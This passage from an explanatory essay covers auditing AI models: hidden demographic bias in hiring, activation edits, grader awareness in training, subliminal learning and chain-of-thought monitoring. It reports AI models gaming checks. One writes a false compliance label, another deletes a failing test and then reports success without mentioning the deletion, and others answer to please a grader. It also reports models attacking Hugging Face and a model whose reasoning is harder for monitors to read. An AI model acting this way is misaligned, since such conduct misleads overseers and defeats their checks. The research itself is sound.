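Unequal selection rates can be just as misleading. If the model had selected every qualified applicant and no one else, it would have selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B.

None of these figures shows whether group membership itself affected the decisions. To test that, researchers change the name on an application, keep everything else the same, and run the model on it again.

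### Realistic details that brought bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test with real résumés from IT workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt contained little else, the model recommended interviews at nearly equal rates across the groups.

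The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed in place, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for only a yes or no.

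Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias, but removing them made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial difference, but it returned when the prompt also required high selectivity. An employer who had tested only the simple prompt would have had no warning of the bias.

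Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention of either. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, but interview rates in this test were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

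One of the résumés described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the candidate's name was Tamika Williams, the model's reply described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the reply cited the same military background as a reason he might not be in the top tier, and rejected him. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and a real log would contain only one of them because each person applies under one name.

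### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other influences that a model's reasoning leaves out:

1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes features that might affect the decision, such as religion or writing style.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
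3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning cited the feature. If it did so in at most 30% of these cases, the feature counts as unmentioned.

The size of the effect depends on the balance between changes in each direction:

effect = (changes in favour − changes against) / number of pairs

Suppose that in a hypothetical test of 2,500 pairs, adding a feature turns 150 rejections into approvals and 60 approvals into rejections. The approval rate rises by 90/2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. A statistical test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 150 to 60. A single changed decision proves little, since random variation changes some decisions in both directions.

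Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models showed an unmentioned preference for women, and five showed one for candidates with names associated with Black people. Most of these preferences were 3 to 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. They also found influences that a standard audit would probably not have covered. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal style.

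Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such features much more often. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5% of replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it often said that an applicant's background was irrelevant, which the method also counts as a mention. A log that mentions race therefore doesn't show whether race affected the decision.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret ones and correctly excluded all the open ones. It can only find influences that are proposed in the first step. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for that reason.

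Other experiments have found different biases. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier field experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit of 14 models, reports that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations, so an employer who switches to a newer model can't assume an old audit still applies.

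### Removing a direction from the activations

Warnings in the prompt had failed, so Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender from the activations of four open models. They ran each model on artificial prompts about people from two groups, averaged the activations for each group at every layer, and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each entry by its usual spread and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u along which the two groups differ.

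The position of an activation v along this direction is the dot product v·u. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose each activation has two numbers, u is (1, 0), and the groups' average positions along u are 6 and 2, so the midpoint b is 4. The activations (6.5, 3) and (1.5, 3) both become (4, 3). The first number no longer distinguishes the groups, and the second is unchanged. Every activation moves along u to a flat surface halfway between the groups, at right angles to u. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to u stay the same.

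A simpler ablation would set the position to zero instead of b. In this example, neither group is normally near zero, so the later layers would receive an unfamiliar input. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

Moving activations to the midpoint reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most settings and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced the difference when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The models had favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The models were probably inferring race from the college, not just responding to its prestige or location, because a direction learned from other prompts about race removed most of the difference.

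The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Closing the gaps between groups probably doesn't account for all of Gemma's rise, so the edit also seems to have made the model more likely to offer interviews in general.

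### What X-rays showed about encoding and use

Karvonen and Marks removed demographic information from the models' activations and saw the decisions change, which is evidence that the models used that information. Many claims about hidden demographic information rest only on showing that someone can decode it. Researchers in medical imaging have argued for years over the difference between being able to decode such information from a model and the model using it.

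In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals they had not been trained on. Patient characteristics that might explain this predicted race much less accurately. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists couldn't recognise them as X-rays.

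This showed that the images contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues also suggested that medical AI systems appear to use it, citing earlier reports that such systems were less accurate for some racial groups. Their own experiments did not test for new differences in accuracy.

They had also taken a network trained to detect disease, frozen it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated this test with two controls. One was a network trained on everyday photographs, which had never processed an X-ray, and the other had random, untrained weights. These were the AUROCs for predicting race on one of their two datasets:

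| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The disease network did no better than the one trained on photographs, so the test can succeed even when a network has never learned anything about race. The new final layer can also give weight to features that the original layer did not use to diagnose disease.

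The networks had wrongly labelled sick Black patients as healthy more often than other sick patients. On one dataset, this difference disappeared when Glocker and colleagues balanced the test images for race, age and how common each disease was. But the network still detected 72% of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78% in White patients. They found no strong evidence that it used race to make the diagnosis, though they accept that their methods could miss a weak link.

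Later studies are divided. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the final-layer test to skin and eye images and links the encoding of race, sex and age to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking more directly whether a model becomes less fair as it encodes an attribute more strongly. In heart ultrasound, race was harder to predict, and *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes most of what the networks could predict to other known differences between patient groups.

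The most detailed test of use so far is by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They removed the linear trace of one patient attribute at a time from the features of six networks, retrained a linear classifier to detect ten findings such as pneumonia, and recorded how much its AUROC fell:

| Attribute | AUROC for decoding it | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
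|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode but mattered least. Removing race also barely changed the difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think this difference mostly reflects how findings are distributed across the groups and chance variation in the smaller ones.

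The removal was incomplete, however. A non-linear classifier could still recover race afterwards with an AUROC of 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic model might use it. AUROC also may not reveal whether a model uses race. If removing race corrected some diagnoses and spoiled as many others, the average could stay the same while individual patients received different results. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the differences in interview rates that Karvonen and Marks measured.

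The same caution applies to language models. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and contrasting ones from beginners. Activations shifted along this direction when users mentioned their race, gender or income, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender. Steering Llama-3-8B towards the beginner end cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. Steering along the direction can therefore change hiring decisions, but this doesn't show that the shifts caused by race or gender are large enough to do so. In the caption to their main chart, Fuentes and Mueller also describe the differences by race and gender as not significant.

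### When changing the name is enough

Rerunning applications with different names directly tests whether a name affects decisions. The test requires no probe, so it works on commercial models whose activations are private. A consistent difference across many pairs of applications is evidence that the model uses the name. The log must contain the full prompt, the exact model version and the settings, since Karvonen and Marks found that a few lines about the company could create or remove a bias.

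The format of the test can also create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models chose between pairs of résumés, and the order and format of the options made one group appear to be selected only 0.39 times as often as the other. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and switching between rating and ranking mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics.

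Finding no difference after a name change is weaker evidence than finding one, because the rest of the application may still reveal the applicant's group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from résumés written for Singapore and varied only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could still identify ethnicity and gender accurately, and tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. An auditor can vary these details too, but only the ones they think to test.

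Internal methods are more useful when the clues are scattered or impossible to edit. Nobody can edit an X-ray to change only the race it suggests, but researchers with access to the model's weights can remove a direction that represents race from the activations and check whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, they have shown only that the diagnosis didn't depend on the information they removed. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removal can also create new bias, which makes it risky as a permanent fix.

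Neither method would necessarily explain why the model rejected 50 qualified applicants from group A. Suppose the model undervalues military experience, which is more common among group A's qualified applicants. Changing their names would not change any decision, and removing the group's direction from the activations might not either. The auditor would discover the problem only by assessing the rejected applications.

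## Training histories that look clean

Training also leaves a selection history, a record of which texts developers trained the model on and how much they rewarded each of its answers. Suppose an auditor reads this record and finds that every rewarded answer was correct and honest. The auditor might conclude that training has produced a model that aims to be correct and honest.

A clean training record doesn't establish that a model learned what its developers intended, because developers mostly score what a model outputs and not how it got there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, but the training record couldn't show this, because going to the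 coin would have earned the same reward in those levels. Moving the coin would distinguish the two behaviors.

To put this generally, let S be the set of cases the developers scored, and let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y in case x. If two networks f and g give the same answer in every case in S, then

sum over S of r(x, f(x)) = sum over S of r(x, g(x))

The two networks get the same scores, however differently they work inside and whatever they would do in other cases.

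A small transformer can go through both stages in a single training run. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one on division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. (For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.) The model got at least 99% of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps after that, it failed almost all the problems outside the training set. By about step 79,000, it got at least 99% of those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A record of the training answers looks nearly the same at step 1,000, when the model had only fitted its examples, and at step 79,000, when it had a general method.

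In both examples, a test on new cases reveals the difference. But the test needs cases where the possible mechanisms lead to different behaviour, and these can be hard to find. For instance, if a model behaves well only because it predicts that its output will be graded, an ordinary test may not help, because test outputs are graded too.

### Some mechanisms are likelier than others

Many mechanisms may fit a training record, but training doesn't make them all equally likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what drives trained models, compares training to Bayesian updating. Written as odds, the comparison is

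odds after training = odds before training × ratio of fit

If two mechanisms earn the same rewards, the ratio of fit is 1, so the rewards don't help distinguish them. If one was nine times as likely as the other at the start, it is still nine times as likely at the end.

The essay discusses several conflicting influences on the starting odds. A single drive to earn reward may be simpler to store than a separate habit for every situation, but habits are faster to use. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training so that it could gain influence later, which makes it more likely that a model has one of them. But many current models finish training without exploiting flaws in the scoring, because they never happened to try it, so they stay closer to what they learned from ordinary text. *Physics of RL* adds that training may favour motives that help a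 model improve its reward quickly. Because these are arguments rather than measurements, an auditor can't yet use them to determine what a particular model has learned.

The internal mechanism also affects what a network learns next. Suppose two networks compute y = a × b × x, the first with a = 1 and b = 4, the second with a = 2 and b = 2. Given x = 1, both output 4, so their developers score them identically. The developers then train both on this input, with a correct output of 5. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With a step size of 0.1, the first network's weights become 1.4 and 4.1, so it now outputs 5.74. The second network's weights both become 2.2, so it outputs 4.84.

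Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, found a way to measure one mechanism directly. They wanted to know how far a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader's preferences. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

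grader gap = share of comprehensions in copy 1 − share in copy 2

If the first copy used comprehensions 75% of the time and the second 45%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. (These figures are invented.)

During a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training, the gap tended to grow from the early to the late versions. When the documents set the user against the developer, with no grader involved, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described. The same pattern appeared in one test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. What the documents said about rewards affected whether the model kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early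 one.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5, trained in the same way, changed far less, which matched those researchers' view that it had learned this behavior less thoroughly.

The o3 result suggests that this kind of training favours attention to the grader. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also found that o3 and newer OpenAI models wrote more about grading and oversight in their reasoning as capabilities training went on. Anyone with access to the written reasoning can count such remarks, but a model can also respond to a grader without mentioning it.

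### A false label in a training transcript

Anthropic found possible examples during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript, the task instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts, but the model wrote a script with macros. At the top, it set a variable, "No_macro_used=True", which had no function in the script.

Anthropic converted the model's activations at those words into text with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool it had used in the audit of Opus 4.6. The descriptions included "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Others mentioned what a grader was likely to check. The model's visible text contained no reasoning about grading.

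Someone who read the whole script could see that the label was false and might well guess its purpose. But a training record may contain only a task, a result and a score. If an automatic check had accepted the label, the record would show a successful attempt that followed the rules, and training would have reinforced whatever led to that attempt.

In a second transcript, the instructions were to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens and included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

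The evidence about the grader is weaker here because the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) said that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, and the descriptions may partly reflect that sentence. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic trusts the descriptions because there were so many of them, and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to learn a feature for graders.

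Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and did not test whether representing a grader affected what the model did in either case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading the activations of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. That figure doesn't measure how often the awareness changed an answer.

### Even answers to a request for an odd number

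Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reward that a model doesn't mention can change its answer. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with one line of code defining a reward that was positive for even numbers and zero for odd ones. The user then asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Without the line of code, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

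According to the NLA descriptions, the model represented that even numbers earned a reward and that this might be an alignment test. To check whether the reward representation mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it with the method that had turned "rabbit" into "mouse" in the couplet. They changed mentions of a reward to mentions of a penalty in the description of the activation at the last character of the reward tag, where information about the reward was strong. They then steered the model at that one character with the resulting vector, averaged over five descriptions.

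The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random vector was added, and it still always answered with a number. The edit changed only whether even numbers were good or bad, so it didn't promote odd numbers directly. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the rule affected its answer.

It's less clear that the model wanted the reward. It may have read the line of code as the developer's real instruction and followed that over the user's request. Changing "reward" to "penalty" would then reverse the instruction as well as the incentive. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which describes an earlier version of the set-up, warns that such results partly reflect how a model tends to interpret the prompt.

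The effect is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward affected how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment involved no training, so it shows how a stated reward can affect an answer, but not what the model has learned from past rewards.

Højmark and colleagues describe a similar test in which a late training version of an OpenAI model explained its answer. It was also asked for an odd number, but its input included a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it should give an even number and answered 4. With Opus 4.6, by contrast, someone who saw the user's request and the answer but not the system prompt would probably think the model had made a silly mistake.

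### What mismatched examples taught

The cause of an odd behaviour is sometimes visible in the training data. The audit of Opus 4.6 showed that early versions answered some English prompts in other languages because their training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Even then, the data didn't show what the model had learned from these pairs. It could have learned to switch languages now and then, or to look for signs of the user's native language and reply in that.

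The NLA descriptions supported the second explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, when the early descriptions mentioned a foreign language, it was nearly always the one the model later switched to. In the Russian case, the message mentioned vodka, which could have prompted the switch, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

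This makes sense given the faulty examples. The writer of a translated prompt had used another language, and the translation may have kept traces of it. A model that learned to detect those traces would predict the replies better than one that switched languages at random.

### A preference passed on through numbers

The mismatched pairs were at least visible to anyone who opened them. Training data can also change a model when every example looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference from lists of numbers, and named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

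1. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continued lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter threw out every reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They trained a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student 50 different questions about its preferences, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

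Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards the figure depended heavily on the system prompt:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each row, the preference was clearest, relative to the rest of its column, when the test prompt matched the training prompt. The other figures in the ChatGPT column are nearly equal, so they probably reflect that prompt's effect and not the number lists. A tester who used Qwen's prompt on the student trained with ChatGPT's would see wolves in under 1% of answers and conclude that no preference had been passed on.

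Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student need to start from the same model, and they proved a theorem that explains why. In outline, suppose that training moves the teacher's weights a small distance Δ from the starting point. For any input, let g be the gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about g·Δ. A student at the same starting point takes a small step to reduce that difference, and its weights move by

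c (g·Δ) g

where c is a small positive number. The dot product of the student's move with the teacher's is

c (g·Δ)²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. A student that started from a different model would have a different gradient, and then the product could have either sign.

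The theorem gives the direction of a small step but not its size, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in practice. It also applies only loosely to teachers that got their preference from an instruction rather than a change to their weights.

Nief and colleagues found that the strength depends on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

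W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here the rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers. With Qwen's prompt in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The preference disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Mentions of other animals peaked at other ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

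These results show that subliminal learning is unreliable in open models, but they don't establish the title's claim that it is an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. The theorem also doesn't depend on LoRA.

Much of the learned change in the student acts at the words that appear in both training and testing. Most of the preference remained when Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it almost vanished when they switched the LoRA on everywhere except at that word.

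The number lists do contain a signal. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the preference passes to the student through the few digits where a teacher with the preference would choose differently from one without it. Leaving those digits out of the student's training stopped the transfer. But someone reading the lists can't identify these digits without running the teacher. The preference would be much easier to find if the training record also kept the name of the model that wrote the data and the instructions it had, since an instruction like "you love wolves" states the preference directly.

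### The same skull from two different networks

The starting point of training affects what a network learns from its data, and the route training takes can affect it too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that reached the same output in different ways. Each network is tiny and draws a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. The picture therefore shows everything the network can do. The activations of each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture.

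One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by randomly altering the networks that generated them. After many generations, one lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, and its picture looked identical to the original.

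The bred network's internal pictures were orderly. Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's internal pictures were irregular and patchy, with no symmetry until the final layer.

To see how this affected behaviour, Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

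A simple function shows how this can happen. These two networks both compute the absolute value of x, where R(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

- Network 1: y = k × (R(x) + R(−x)), with k = 1
- Network 2: y = a × R(x) + b × R(−x), with a = 1 and b = 1

If k changes to 1.1, both sides of the graph become steeper and the graph stays symmetric. If a changes to 1.1, only the right side becomes steeper. Network 1 stores the symmetry once, while network 2 has two separate halves that happen to match.

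Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the orderly kind a unified factored representation.

Kumar and colleagues also tried other combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. In both tests, the bred skull still varied in meaningful ways and the trained one didn't. This is evidence against the objection that the trained network might be just as orderly when units are examined in combination instead of singly.

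The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because Picbreeder's users kept choosing among altered versions of a network and so favoured networks whose alterations looked interesting. The bred skull's ancestors had in effect passed many rounds of the test that Kumar and colleagues later applied, while gradient descent optimised only the match to one picture. This supports the argument about selection, since two processes that selected for different things produced the same picture with different internals. It's weaker evidence that gradient descent must produce a patchwork, and Sheppard and colleagues found that it needn't. They trained one network by gradient descent to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, trained a second to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. The first network's internals were much more regular as a result.

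Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for practical consequences by repeatedly retraining networks on one part of a pattern, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and checking what happened to the rest. Orderly networks preserved the rest of the pattern much better than networks trained in the usual way. But this advantage depended on the variations suiting the orderly network's structure, and too large a change could break that structure as well.

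Whether large language models have the same problem is an open question. Kumar and colleagues point to inconsistent answers as a sign of it. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures may mean that a model has separate methods for the same task, but a single method that works badly on unfamiliar material could also cause them.

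GPT-4 added up the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data may have merged the separate methods into one, or may only have covered more cases while leaving the methods separate. The correct answers fit both explanations, and there is no bred counterpart of GPT-4 to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues also accept that language models differ in important ways from the small networks they studied.

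## Written reasoning that leaves out what shaped the answer

In the odd-number experiment, an OpenAI model wrote that it should give an even number and then did so, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an even number with no explanation. Most leading models now write out some reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is often the most informative part of a log because it can include plans and doubts that aren't in the answer.

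METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measured how much an agent's written reasoning helps language-model monitors catch it working on a hidden side task. According to its *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), seeing GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of cases the monitors caught by over 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors already caught it very often without them.

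The reasoning also matters after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, whom Kahn (2026) interviewed for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*

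But written reasoning is still output. Let x be the prompt, c the reasoning and y the answer. The model picks each token of the reasoning, and then the answer, from the probabilities

p(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) and p(y | x, c)

A model can use both the prompt and its written reasoning when it produces an answer, so a line in the prompt can change the answer without affecting the reasoning. A preference learned in training can do the same, since it is in the weights and needn't appear in the prompt or the reasoning. Developers usually reward the answer, which reinforces reasoning that helps the model reach it, whether or not that reasoning includes every influence.

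### Finding a cause that the text leaves out

To find an omission, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer without relying on what the model wrote. The simplest way is to introduce an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and check whether the model switches to that option. If it does, they search its reasoning for any mention of the hint.

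Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions, first without a hint and then with a hint toward one option, and 300 answers change to the hinted option (the numbers are invented). Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because models don't always answer the same way twice. So the researchers also ask the questions twice without a hint, and find that 20 answers change to that option by chance. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 90 of the 300 cases, it omits the hint in the other 210. Even if all 20 chance changes are among those 210, the hint changed about 190 answers without appearing in the reasoning.

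The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues worked the same way, with an applicant's religion in place of the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned the religion.

Leaving out the hint doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The model may be unable to detect that the hint affected its answer, or it may have written an argument for the option it was already likely to choose.

### When a model has to write its steps

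A model can follow a hint without writing it down because following it takes very little computation. Long calculations are different because of how transformers work.

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces, and a step that depends on an earlier step's result has to happen in a later layer. If a model has 40 layers and each step of a calculation takes two, it can do at most 20 dependent steps before it must output a token. It can also use activations from earlier positions, but this doesn't allow more steps in a row, because a result from layer 30 is available only from layer 31 onwards. Only the written token goes back to the first layer. A calculation with 100 dependent steps therefore takes at least five passes, with four tokens written before the answer. In practice it would probably take many more, because each token carries only about 17 bits.

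The main reason to expect that long reasoning leaves a record is a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested how well a monitor could detect various properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Longer reasoning usually revealed more, reading the reasoning worked better than reading only the actions, and leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

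OpenAI relies on a similar argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its reasoning. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could encode hidden reasoning in ordinary text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In one test, Astra had to covertly solve an unrelated maths problem, and a monitor that looked for such work in the full record always found it.

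*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, objects that a task can require writing without requiring the model to write down the incriminating part. Someone plotting a revolution could keep a notebook of train times and egg prices, and the secret police would learn little from it. The limit on layers forces a model to write down some intermediate results, but it doesn't determine which ones. The maths test is a favourable case for the monitor because the steps the model had to write were the ones the monitor was looking for.

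### Harder problems with nothing written

The number of steps a model can do without writing them down also depends on how well it uses its layers, which is improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

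The institute gave models maths problems and had them answer without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about 6 minutes. (The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and don't describe how long the model takes.)

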